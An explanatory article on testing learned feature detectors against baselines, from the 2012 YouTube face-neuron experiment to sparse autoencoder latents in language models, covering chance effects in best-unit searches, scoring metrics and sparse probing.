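# Testing learned feature detectors against random weights, linear filters, autoencoders and K-means

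## Feature learners, concepts and the need for a baseline

In machine learning, a feature detector is a part of a model whose output rises when the input has some property, such as containing an edge, a face or a French sentence. Engineers can build one by training a classifier on labelled examples. Detectors also appear in networks trained without labels, where their origin is much less obvious. Training may have produced them, but the network's design or an easy test may account for most of a detector's score. Researchers separate these possibilities by giving the same task to a simpler alternative, called a baseline, and comparing the results.

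In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) trained a large network on unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. One of its neurons separated faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy. Answering "no" to every test image would score 64.8%, the share of test images without a face. The question is how much of the 16.9-percentage-point difference the training explains.

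### Units, concepts and the algorithms that connect them

A unit is one output of a learning algorithm, and it gives one number per input. Each neuron in the 2012 network is a unit, and it might give 0.3 or −1.2 for a particular photograph. A concept is a category that people have labelled, such as "contains a face" or "is written in French". Nothing in unlabelled training links units to concepts. Researchers find a "face unit" by searching through the units after training, using labelled images, and picking the one that fits best.

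A feature learner is any algorithm that builds units from unlabelled data. Autoencoders are one large family of feature learners. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through an internal code. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe it as an encoder that turns the input x into a code z, and a decoder that turns z into a reconstruction x̂. Training reduces the squared error ‖x̂ − x‖² and needs no labels, because the target is the input itself. A colour image of 200 by 200 pixels is a list of 120,000 numbers, which an autoencoder with a code of 1,000 units has to rebuild from only 1,000 numbers. Units that capture something recurrent in the data reduce the error, so if faces recur often enough, one of those units may come to track faces, though this isn't guaranteed.

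Sparsity is the requirement that only a few units be active for any one input. This makes sense for data such as news headlines, because a collection may cover thousands of subjects while each headline covers only two or three. A sparse code can therefore have more units than the input has numbers, provided most units are zero for each input.

K-means starts with K points, assigns every example to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its examples, and repeats until the points settle. These final points are called centroids. Suppose the images have four pixels, two above and two below, with 0 for black and 1 for white. With K = 2, the algorithm might settle on (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1), light over dark, and (0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9), dark over light. The image (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2) then belongs to the first cluster. Plain K-means records only which centroid is nearest, and Bengio, Courville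 and Vincent (2012) point out in *Representation Learning* that such a code can express little. Ten clusters distinguish ten kinds of input, whereas ten units that switch on and off independently can form 1,024 patterns.

A linear filter is simpler still. It scores an input by a weighted sum, or by its similarity to one fixed template. With weights (1, 1, −1, −1), the light-over-dark image above scores 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 1.4. Its reverse, (0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.8), scores −1.4, and a uniform grey image scores 0. The filter detects "light above dark" well, but it fails on "has a horizontal edge", a concept that includes both striped images and excludes the grey one. The grey image is the exact average of the two striped ones, so its weighted sum falls midway between theirs whatever the weights. Squaring the output separates the striped images from the grey one (1.96, 1.96 and 0), but squaring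 is a nonlinear step. Stacking more linear filters does not help because, as Bengio and colleagues note, a linear operation on top of another is again linear.

### Why anyone wanted to learn without labels

Around 2010, building a face detector meant collecting a large set of images, labelling the ones with faces, often drawing a box around each face, and training on those labels. For many categories, nobody had such a set. The alternative was to design features by hand, which Bengio and colleagues describe as important but labour-intensive. From 2006, researchers could also train a network one layer at a time on unlabelled data, then adjust all the layers together using whatever labels existed. Methods that learned their own features won both transfer-learning contests held in 2011, in which a system must apply what it learned on one task to another.

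Most of these algorithms had found only edges and blobs, however, so a unit for faces would have been a new kind of result. It would also have been relevant to neuroscience, because some neurons in the human brain appear to respond very selectively to faces or even to particular people. Le and colleagues wanted to know whether such selectivity could arise from unlabelled experience alone. If it could, they argued informally, a baby might in principle learn to group faces by having seen many of them. That inference holds only if training caused the selectivity. If an untrained network separated faces just as well, the experiment would have no bearing on what a baby learns from seeing them.

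Training with labels soon became the leading approach in computer vision again. In 2012 a network trained this way lowered the best error rate on the 1,000-category benchmark of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 26.1% to 15.3%.

### What each baseline rules out

The comparisons in the 2012 experiment correspond to different explanations for the 16.9 points. One explanation is the architecture. Engineers designed the network so that, even before it processes an image, each neuron covers a small patch, pooling layers tolerate small distortions, and normalisation layers even out contrast. The network also has so many units that a search using labels will find some that respond to faces by chance. The random-weight baseline keeps the architecture and the search but removes the training. Researchers leave every parameter at its random initial value and look for the best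 unit as before. A score close to 81.7% would mean that training had added almost nothing to this measurement. This is the most important comparison for judging what training contributes, because it changes only the training.

The test may be easy, though, because portraits tend to place a light oval near the middle of the frame, and a single template of that oval might separate them from pictures of arbitrary objects. The linear filter is a check for this. If the best filter did as well as the best unit, the unit's accuracy would not be evidence that it can detect faces of different sizes, positions and angles. Training might still have produced the unit, but it would have used a lot of computation to arrive at a template.

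Comparisons with other autoencoders and K-means address a narrower doubt, that training matters but the choice of algorithm does not. Two papers from the time gave good grounds for this doubt. Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, tested several off-the-shelf feature learners and concluded that simple factors, such as the number of units, may matter more than the learning algorithm or the depth of the network. Coates, Karpathy and Ng (2012), in *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, found features sensitive to human faces using a system based on K-means and a second clustering method. The network of Le and colleagues was itself a sparse autoencoder, so the autoencoders it is compared with have a plainer design. If the simpler methods did equally well, the result would be due to training on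 unlabelled images and not to the particular network.

None of these comparisons can replace another. A trained unit may outperform every random unit and still be no better than a template. It may also outperform every template even though training contributed little, because an untrained network is also nonlinear and can make distinctions that no weighted sum can.

### The same question inside language models

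A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Looking at a layer's neurons one by one often fails to show what the layer represents, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the layer encodes more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a particular combination of neurons.

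The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to recover those directions. For an activation vector x it computes

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first equation is the encoder and the second is the decoder. W_enc and W_dec are learned weight matrices, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is a latent, the SAE's version of a unit. A latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which is what it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) insist on keeping the two directions separate.

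In the standard version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the latents, with λ setting the balance. Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct, but as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training cannot minimise it directly. With the size penalty, the SAE could halve every latent and double every decoder direction, which would lower the penalty without making the latents any sparser. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder direction at one. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each input.

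In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on activations of 2,304 numbers from the language model Gemma-2-2B, with target levels of 80 to 320 active latents. Among so many latents, researchers find some with short descriptions, such as "Arabic text" or "citations in scientific papers". As in 2012, training uses no labels, and a few units in a huge pool match a human category strikingly well. Bricken and colleagues themselves asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of such features or whether the features are a convenient description after the fact, and left the question open.

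Le and colleagues trained their network on pixels, whereas an SAE is trained on numbers computed by another network, which complicates the baselines. Each latent depends on two rounds of training, the language model's and the SAE's. A latent may fire on French because of either round, or just because French text contains distinctive words, which even an untrained model passes along in some form. "Random weights" can therefore refer to two different experiments. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomise the language model and train the SAE as usual; they argue that a sound measure should distinguish features learned in training from by-products of the data or the architecture. Korznikov and colleagues keep the trained language model and hold part of the SAE at or near its random starting values.

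### Carrying information and using it

All these baselines concern the information a unit carries. A unit carries information about a concept if its output helps in guessing whether the concept is present. A model uses that information if removing it would change the model's behaviour. The difference mattered little in practice for the 2012 face unit, because that network was trained only to reconstruct its input, but it matters a good deal for a language model, where people want to know why the model produced a particular answer.

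Linear probes are linear classifiers that researchers train with concept labels on a model's activations. A probe that detects a concept accurately shows that the activations contain information about it, but Barez and colleagues warn that later layers may never access that information, as when it is left over from earlier processing. The problem is worse with more flexible classifiers. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) cites the concern that a complex probe may infer features the network itself does not use.

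Finding out about use takes an intervention. In amnesic probing, researchers take the direction w that a probe has found and subtract from the activation h whatever lies along it:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Subtracting the component of h = (3, 4) along w = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). If the model then does worse at its task, the removed information probably contributed, though the subtraction may also have damaged other concepts that share the direction. If the model does equally well, the information may still matter, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

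For an SAE, the corresponding step is to set one latent to zero. Liu and Deng did this in the language models Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B for latents whose decoder direction pointed at a coherent group of output tokens. They measured the change in the model's score for the token most closely associated with each latent, and compared it with the effect of removing a latent of matched size that fired at the same position but had no such group. The chosen latent had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs, with median changes of 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the matched latents. This is partly expected, because the chosen latents already pointed at the tokens in question, but the experiment also shows that the effect survives the layers in between.

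A latent's description poorly predicts whether it will pass such a test. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad and colleagues scored latents separately for how well they track the input and how strongly they shift the model's output. Latents with high output scores steered the generated text towards a concept much more effectively than latents that tracked the input well, even when the latter looked relevant to the concept.

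## How one unit is scored as a concept detector

The face neuron's 81.7% came from a search in which Le and colleagues scored every neuron separately on 37,000 labelled test images. They took 13,026 faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild and 23,974 other pictures from ImageNet.

1. Record the neuron's output for each test image.
2. Find its lowest and highest outputs and place 20 equally spaced thresholds between them. For outputs running from −2.1 to 2.1, the thresholds would be −1.9, −1.7 and so on up to 1.9.
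3. At each threshold, answer "face" for every image above it and "no face" for the rest. Keep the best accuracy of the 20.
4. Repeat for all neurons and report the highest accuracy found.

The resulting best-unit score is compared with the always-no score of 64.8%. Relative to always answering "no", each face above the threshold (a hit) corrects a mistake and each non-face above it (a false alarm) creates one, so a unit's gain in correct answers is its hits minus its false alarms. For the face neuron, that gain was about 6,250 images, but the score does not show how many hits and false alarms produced it. The neuron could have detected 48% of the faces with no false alarms, or all of them with about 6,800 false alarms.

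This procedure uses the test images' labels twice, to choose the neuron and to choose its threshold. Le and colleagues call these images a hold-out set, but the images were held out only from the network's training, so some of the chosen neuron's score could be luck.

### How much luck adds

If a unit's output is unrelated to faces, its gain follows a random walk as we lower the threshold. We sort the images by the unit's output, highest first, and lower the threshold past one image at a time. Each image is a face with probability p = 0.352, in which case the gain rises by one, and otherwise the gain falls by one. The walk drifts downwards because non-faces are more common.

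Let u be the chance that this walk ever gets one step above its starting point. Either the first step goes up, or it goes down and the walk then has to climb two steps, which has probability u²:

u = p + (1 − p)u²

The solutions are 1 and p/(1 − p), and the second applies when p is below one half. A gain of g requires g such climbs in a row, so its probability is

(p/(1 − p))^g

With p = 0.352 the fraction is 0.543. The chance of a gain of 5 images is about 1 in 20, and the chance of a gain of 19 is about 1 in 100,000. If the network had 100,000 independent units, the luckiest would gain about 19 images, or 0.05 percentage points. A pool ten times larger would add fewer than four more images, so luck explains practically none of the 16.9 points. Even these figures overestimate the gain from luck, because the calculation allows a threshold after every image instead of only 20 thresholds, and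 real neurons often duplicate one another.

Small, balanced test sets are much less forgiving. When half the examples are positive, the walk has no downward drift, and only the number of examples, n, limits how far it can wander. The chance of a gain of g is then about exp(−2g²/n). Setting this equal to 1/M, for M independent units, gives the accuracy that the luckiest one should reach:

0.5 + √(ln M / 2n)

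For 65,000 units, a common size for an SAE, and 200 examples, this comes to about 67%. If a researcher searched that many latents and found one that picked out French texts with 67% accuracy, the result would be no better than chance could produce from pure noise. With 2,000 examples, the figure falls to about 55%. The number of units matters far less than the number of examples, since a tenfold increase to 650,000 units with 200 examples only raises the figure to 68%.

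### Taking the luck out

The simplest remedy is to choose the unit and its threshold on one set of examples and score them on another. The highest-scoring noise unit reached 67% because its ordering of the 200 examples happened to agree with their labels. On new examples, its expected score is 50%, with a standard error of 3.5 points if there are 200 of them. A unit that really tracks the concept keeps most of its score.

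Researchers can also correct for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without adjusting for their number. The 2025 paper deliberately repeats the mistake on a BERT language model with randomised weights. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, it correlates many summaries of the model's activations with whether each sentence is positive or negative, and marks the correlations whose p-values are below 0.05. Some pass, as one in 20 unrelated measurements will on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, so a test of 65,000 units would require a p-value below about 0.0000008. According to the paper,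 its correlations would probably not pass such a correction.

The third remedy is an equally selected baseline, chosen by the same search on the same images over a similar number of units. Luck then inflates both best-unit scores by about the same amount and largely cancels out of the difference. Le and colleagues compared their network with baselines of this kind. Their pools differed in size, with 100,000 candidates for the linear filter and 30,000 K-means centroids, but by the formula above this changes the score expected from luck by only about two images. Matching the sizes is still useful because a larger pool can contain a genuinely better unit.

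An untrained baseline can also reveal effects that don't come from training, which held-out data cannot. The best neuron in the untrained network, at 67.0%, beat the always-no score by about 800 images, compared with about 19 expected by chance. Some random neurons must therefore respond to a property that differs between the two sets of pictures, perhaps brightness or contrast. That response would carry over to new images from the same sources, so a held-out test would confirm it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats these as the harder cases, where an effect is large relative to chance but not relative to a randomised network.

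### Four metrics and one rare concept

Accuracy is an acceptable measure when 35% of the examples are positive, but most concepts are rarer than that. Suppose a test set has 1,000 sentences, 10 of them in French, and consider two units that output only 0 or 1. The broad unit is on for all 10 French sentences and for 40 others. The narrow unit is on for 6 of the French sentences and no others.

| Metric | Always "no" | Broad unit | Narrow unit |
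|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Logistic loss (lower is better) | 0.056 | 0.025 | 0.026 |

Measured by accuracy, the broad unit does worse than always answering no, because its 40 false alarms outnumber its 10 hits. Accuracy also compresses the differences between useful detectors, since even a perfect one would beat the always-no score by only one percentage point.

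The ROC curve plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the threshold changes. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a random positive gets a higher output than a random negative, with ties counting half. On the broad unit, each French sentence gets a higher output than 950 of the 990 non-French sentences and ties with the other 40, so the AUC is 0.98. The 40 false alarms barely lower the AUC because they are only 4% of the negatives.

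False positives strongly affect the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are positive, and recall is the share of positives that the unit flags. Only 10 of the 50 sentences the broad unit flags are French, so its precision is 0.20. The narrow unit has perfect precision up to a recall of 0.6, and the area under its curve is 0.60.

For the logistic loss, a researcher fits a weight w and an offset b that turn the unit's output z into a probability σ(wz + b), where σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1. The loss is the average of −ln(probability given to the correct answer). For the broad unit, the best fit approaches a 20% chance of French when the unit is on and 0% when it is off. For the narrow unit, the probabilities are close to 100% and 0.4%. The two losses are nearly equal, and both are less than half the loss from predicting 1% every time.

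The broad unit scores higher as a French detector by AUC, the narrow unit scores higher by precision-recall, and their logistic losses are nearly equal. The right choice depends on the use. Someone collecting sentences for a translator to check may prefer the broad unit, but anyone who labels it "French" should know that four-fifths of the sentences that activate it are in another language.

Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, searched for the best SAE latent for each of 61 classification tasks by fitting a one-dimensional probe to every latent and recording the lowest logistic loss. The method takes little compute, but they caution that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. The formula, as written, also selects and scores the latent on the same examples, as the 2012 procedure did.

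### Detectors that miss most of their concept

*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) examines several measures of selectivity on AlexNet, an image classifier trained with labels. Some measures use only a unit's strongest responses. For example, earlier researchers called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same kind of object. Another measure is (μ_A − μ_B)/(μ_A + μ_B), where μ_A is the unit's average output for one class and μ_B is its average output for everything else.

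One AlexNet unit looked like an excellent Monarch butterfly detector by both measures. Monarchs made up 59 of its top 60 images, and its class-average score was 0.92. But those 59 were about 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the data, and the unit's output was exactly zero for another 72. Gale and colleagues then lowered the threshold to maximise recall plus specificity (the share of non-Monarchs left unflagged). At that threshold the unit detected far more Monarchs, but over 99% of the images it flagged were not Monarchs.

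Gale and colleagues concluded that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. The 5% recall supports this better than the 99% does. Fewer than 0.2% of the roughly 720,000 images were Monarchs, so if even a tenth of the other images passed the threshold, there would be about 72,000 of them, and almost any single unit would look poor by that standard. They accept that what counts as a detector is partly a matter of terminology, and that the unit responds to some feature more common in Monarchs than in other images.

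The 2012 face neuron is open to both criticisms. Le and colleagues displayed the 48 test images that activated it most, which shows only its strongest responses. Its accuracy also depends on a test set with unusually many faces. Suppose the neuron detected 70% of them. Given its accuracy, it would then have wrongly flagged 12% of the other images, and about three in four of the images it flagged would have been faces. If only 3% of the images contained faces, that share would fall to about 15% with the same neuron and threshold. The 3% figure is realistic because a standard face-finding program found faces in fewer than 3% of small patches sampled from the YouTube frames.

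In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the metrics more generally. They started with units whose correct concept they had identified, then corrupted the labels. In the missing-labels test they removed a random half of the positive labels, which makes the concept too narrow. In the extra-labels test they doubled the number of positive labels by adding random ones, which makes it too broad. A sound metric should give the unit a lower score in both cases. They ran both tests on 18 metrics, using vision and language models, and counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

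Accuracy fell for only 24% of units when labels were missing and for 70% when there were extra labels. AUC depends on whether the unit's output is used to predict the concept or the reverse. When the output predicted the concept, as in the French example, AUC fell for only 53% of units in the missing-labels test. When the concept predicted the output, it fell for 59% in the extra-labels test. Five metrics passed all the tests: correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, intersection over union (the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in either), and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2PR/(P + R).

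Suppose, for example, that a unit detects the French sentences perfectly, but 5 of their 10 labels are deleted. The unit now fires on twice as many sentences as are labeled French, yet its AUC is still 0.997 and its accuracy 99.5%. The precision-recall area halves to 0.50, and F1 falls to 0.67. Oikarinen and colleagues trace most failures to this kind of imbalance. For ideal units active on more than 10% of inputs, nearly all the metrics passed the extra-labels test. A balanced test set therefore makes accuracy and AUC more informative, but it hides how often a unit would raise false alarms in ordinary data. Oikarinen and colleagues present passing the test as necessary for a metric to be reliable, but not sufficient.

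### Sparse probing

The current form of the best-unit search is sparse probing. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the neurons of seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that uses at most k units. With k = 1, it has a weight and an offset on a single unit, which amounts to a threshold. Larger values of k allow for concepts spread over several units.

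Trying every combination soon becomes impossible, since 65,536 latents contain about 10²² groups of five. Researchers therefore rank the units individually and keep the top k. They usually rank them by the size of the difference between a unit's average output on positive examples and its average on negatives. Gurnee and colleagues also tried other rankings, including mutual information, which measures how much knowing the output reduces uncertainty about the label. For each ranking, they trained a logistic probe on the chosen units and calculated its F1 score on separate test examples.

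*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite, includes a widely used version of this test for SAEs. The test has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as identifying a text's language, its programming language or the profession of the person it describes. Each text passes through the language model and the SAE, and the benchmark averages each latent's activation over the text's tokens. It then ranks the latents by mean difference, trains a logistic probe on the top 1, 2 or 5 using 4,000 examples, and scores the probe on another 1,000. At least 20% of the examples in each task are positive, so always answering no can score as high as 80%.

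Scoring on these held-out examples keeps chance in the search from inflating the k = 1 score, but the selected latent may not be the best detector. Latents are ranked by mean difference, which depends on their scale. A latent that averages 5.0 on French and 4.0 on other languages ranks above one that averages 0.9 and 0.1, even if the first varies so widely that it separates the languages badly. Karvonen and colleagues chose this ranking because it is simple and had performed about as well as more complex methods in the 2023 work.

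The versions also measure different things. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) takes activations from a text's last token only and scores probes by AUC. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) ranks latents by their individual F1 scores and then requires all of the top few to be active at once. It also proves that in an SAE that sets negative values to zero, a single latent can separate a concept perfectly only if the smallest convex region around the concept's examples does not touch the smallest convex region around all other examples. The striped and grey images described earlier fail this condition. A low k = 1 score may therefore reflect how the concept's examples are arranged and not a fault in the SAE's training.

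The choice of negative examples matters as much as the choice of metric. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for a "politician" neuron. If the negatives are other people's names, a neuron for anything political will score just as well, and if they are random words, so will a neuron for people in general. Averaging over a text's tokens makes units even harder to tell apart, since a unit for French nouns and a unit for French verbs can both pass as a unit for French. High precision with low recall suggests a unit narrower than the concept, while low precision with high recall suggests a broader unit or one that responds to several unrelated things.

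Scores on held-out examples are also somewhat noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the SAEBench probing test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The average accuracy at k = 1 was 72.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. From this, Chanin calculated that two SAEs tested once each must differ by at least 3.5 points for the difference to be reliable. Using 113 datasets instead of five, along with a more careful fitting procedure, reduced this threshold to 0.4 points. A two-point gap between a trained and a partly random SAE on the original test could therefore come from the seed alone.

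To test whether sparse probing measures anything real, Chanin generated artificial activations from 16,384 known directions and trained 35 SAEs on them, each with 4,096 latents. For single features within the SAEs' capacity, accuracy at k = 1 had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the decoder directions matched the true ones. For features beyond their capacity, the correlation was 0.01, as it should be. The test was much worse at telling good SAEs apart. At k = 16, almost every trained SAE scored above 99% on the single features within capacity, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin also compared four variants of one SAE design on a real language model, using three random seeds for each, and the original k = 1 test ranked a different variant first for each seed.

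## The 2012 experiment on faces, bodies and cats

Le and colleagues suspected that feature learners had found little beyond edges and blobs because researchers shrank their images and networks to make training practical. They enlarged both, training on 200-by-200-pixel frames when 32 by 32 was typical. To avoid near-duplicates, they took only one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network had about a billion trainable weights, compared with around 10 million in other large networks, and trained for three days on 1,000 machines.

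### How the network learned

The network has three stages, each made up of a filtering layer, a pooling layer and a normalisation layer. A neuron in a filtering layer computes a weighted sum over a small window of the layer below. In the first stage, that window covers 18 by 18 pixels in three colours, so each neuron has 972 weights.

A pooling neuron takes a 5-by-5 neighbourhood of filter outputs and computes the square root of the sum of their squares (L2 pooling). If two of the outputs are 3 and −4 and the rest are zero, the result is 5. It stays 5 if the two values swap positions, as they might when the image shifts slightly.

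Local contrast normalisation then subtracts a weighted average of the neighbouring outputs and divides by a measure of their overall size. Doubling a picture's contrast doubles every input to this layer, and the division cancels this out.

Most image networks reuse each filter at every position. Le and colleagues gave every position its own weights, which accounts for much of the parameter count. They argued that this lets neurons learn to tolerate changes other than shifts, such as rotation.

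Training adjusted only the filters and the weights that rebuild the input from them. For each stage it minimised

Σᵢ ( ‖W₂W₁ᵀxᵢ − xᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀxᵢ)²) )

Here xᵢ is the i-th input to the stage, W₁ contains the filters, and W₂ contains the weights that reconstruct the input. The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second term, Hⱼ sums the squared outputs of the filters in pool j with fixed, equal weights, and ε is a small constant. λ = 0.1 sets the balance between the two terms.

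The second term is a sparsity penalty on whole pools. Suppose four filters give 3, 4, 0 and 0 for some image, and each pool contains two filters. Ignoring ε, the penalty is √(9 + 16) + 0 = 5 if the two active filters share a pool, and 3 + 4 = 7 if they are in different pools. Training therefore tends to group filters that respond to the same images, such as filters for one edge at slightly different positions. The pooling neuron then responds to the edge at any of those positions.

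Le and colleagues trained the three stages together on the sum of their objectives. They ran five copies of the network, each on 169 machines. Each copy trained on a fifth of the images and exchanged updates with the others through central servers.

### The test images

The YouTube frames most often showed body parts and pets, so Le and colleagues tested for human bodies and cat faces as well as human faces. They kept the proportion of positives nearly the same in all three test sets, so always answering "no" scores 64.8% on each.

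The cat test used 10,000 pictures from a dataset built for detecting cat heads as positives and 18,409 random ImageNet pictures as negatives. The face test also took its positives from a specialised collection and its negatives from a general one.

For bodies, Le and colleagues drew all 13,026 positives and 23,974 negatives from the benchmark that Keller, Enzweiler and Gavrila describe in *A New Benchmark for Stereo-Based Pedestrian Detection*. Its black-and-white images come from cameras on a car driving through city streets. Keller and colleagues made 15,660 cut-outs from 3,915 pedestrians by shifting and mirroring them, so the 13,026 positives contain each pedestrian about three times on average. They made the negatives by cropping random regions from street footage without pedestrians. Their standard set has only about 15,600 negatives, so Le and colleagues presumably cropped more, though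 they do not mention it.

### The scores

For the linear filters, Le and colleagues cut 100,000 random patches, each the size of a test image, from the training frames. A filter's output was the cosine similarity between its patch and the test image. The autoencoders had three or six layers, small windows like those of the main network, and sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. K-means used 30,000 centroids on images reduced to 40 by 40 pixels. Le and colleagues limited these methods to the same 1,000 machines for three days and tuned their settings within that limit. They also retrained the main network without its normalisation layers.

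| Best unit in | Faces | Bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" (no unit) | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Same network, random weights | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Linear filters | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| First layer of the trained network | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Autoencoder, 3 layers | 72.3% | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| Autoencoder, 6 layers | 70.9% | 69.8% | 68.3% |
| K-means | 72.5% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
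| Trained network without normalisation | 78.5% | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Full trained network | 81.7% | 76.8% | 74.6% |

The paper has a few small inconsistencies. Le and colleagues also give 76.7% for bodies and 74.8% for cats, and in the text they give 67.2% for the best linear filter on cats. They attribute the 71.0% for faces to a network with only one layer in the text, but to the first layer of the full network in the table's caption. The numerical differences are at most 0.6 points, too small to affect the main comparisons.

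The full network's lead, in percentage points, is as follows.

| Lead over | Faces | Bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 14.7 | 10.3 | 8.6 |
| Best linear filter | 7.7 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| Best rival feature learner | 9.2 | 5.6 | 6.1 |

For each concept, training accounts for 86 to 88% of the gain over always answering "no", and the architecture and the search for a good unit account for the rest. Most of the benefit of training appears only above the first layer. The best first-layer unit beats the best random unit by 4.0 points on faces and by about one point or less on bodies and cats, so better edge detectors alone would not explain the final scores.

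The best linear filter achieved 54% of the network's gain on faces, but only 28% on bodies and 31% on cats. None of the rival feature learners matched that filter on faces. It could itself be a photograph of a face, because up to 3,000 of the 100,000 patches would show one. A single template can therefore do fairly well on the face test, so the network's 81.7% is less impressive than the comparison with 64.8% suggests.

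Le and colleagues also checked whether the face neuron still responds to faces after changes that would make a template fail to match. They shifted and rescaled ten face images, and used ten sequences of heads turning by up to 90 degrees. The neuron's average response remained strong. They then searched numerically for the input that activates the neuron most, and the result looked like a face. Both findings are consistent with a face detector, but ten faces is a small sample, and the paper doesn't report either test for a random unit or a linear filter.

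### Training without faces

Comparing a trained network with a random one shows that training helped, but not which training images were responsible. A network trained on almost any large collection of photographs would learn something about edges, texture and blur. That might be enough to separate portraits from pictures of objects, even if the network had never processed a face.

Le and colleagues tested this by changing the training data. They ran a face detector from OpenCV, an image-processing library, over the training set, removed every image in which it found a face, and trained the network again. The best unit's score on the face test fell to 72.5%. Combined with the other scores, this divides the 16.9-point gain into three parts:

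- 2.2 points from the untrained network (64.8% to 67.0%);
- 5.5 points from training on images without detected faces (67.0% to 72.5%);
- 9.2 points from adding the images with faces (72.5% to 81.7%).

About 63% of the gain from training therefore depended on the images with faces. Le and colleagues describe 72.5% as no better than simple linear filters, and it is 1.5 points below the best filter's score.

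This is much better evidence for learning from faces than the random-weight comparison, but the 9.2 points may not be due to faces alone. Removing a frame with a face also removes the person's hair and clothes and the room around them. The network also had fewer images to learn from, and the paper does not report how many fewer. Removing the same number of random frames would have shown how much the loss of data mattered. The control could also understate how much faces contributed, because the detector surely missed some faces and the network could still learn from those.

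The paper has no such control for bodies or cats. It shows that training raised the scores for those concepts, but not whether the training images had to include bodies or cats.

### Differences between the image sources

The face test has a confound, a second difference between the two classes that could produce the same result, because its faces and its other pictures came from different collections. Huang, Mattar and colleagues (2008) built the face collection from images in news articles on the web, which they selected with an automatic face detector. They acknowledged that using news images introduced biases, such as few badly lit pictures. A unit could score well by responding to the lighting or sharpness of press photographs rather than to faces.

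Backgrounds may also matter, since about four-fifths of each picture lies outside the detector's box around the face. *LFWcrop Face Dataset* keeps only the central part of each image, out of concern that backgrounds could inflate the accuracy of face-matching programs. The 2012 network had a different task, telling faces from objects, but it could have used the same backgrounds.

A difference in style between the collections would help all the methods, so it should inflate the gaps between them less than the scores themselves. It could still widen the gaps, because a trained network may be better than a random one at picking up blur or lighting. The face-removal control limits this explanation. A network trained on the remaining frames could still learn about lighting and sharpness, yet it reached only 72.5%. Style could explain the other 9.2 points only if the network needed the deleted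 frames to learn about style. This is a much narrower objection, though still a possible one, since pictures of people probably resemble press photographs more than pictures of furniture do.

Labeling errors in the test probably made the network look worse than it was. Le and colleagues drew the negative examples at random from ImageNet, which contains people and cats, so a unit that correctly responded to a face in one of those pictures was counted as giving a false alarm. Such errors lower the scores of good detectors more than those of poor ones, so they would tend to shrink the gaps between the network and the methods it was compared with.

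The body test removes most of the confound because both classes are black-and-white street images from the same benchmark. Neither colour nor the difference between press and general photographs can separate them. The network still beat random weights by 10.3 points and the best linear filter by 8.7. If the face result had depended entirely on mismatched collections, these gaps should have been much smaller.

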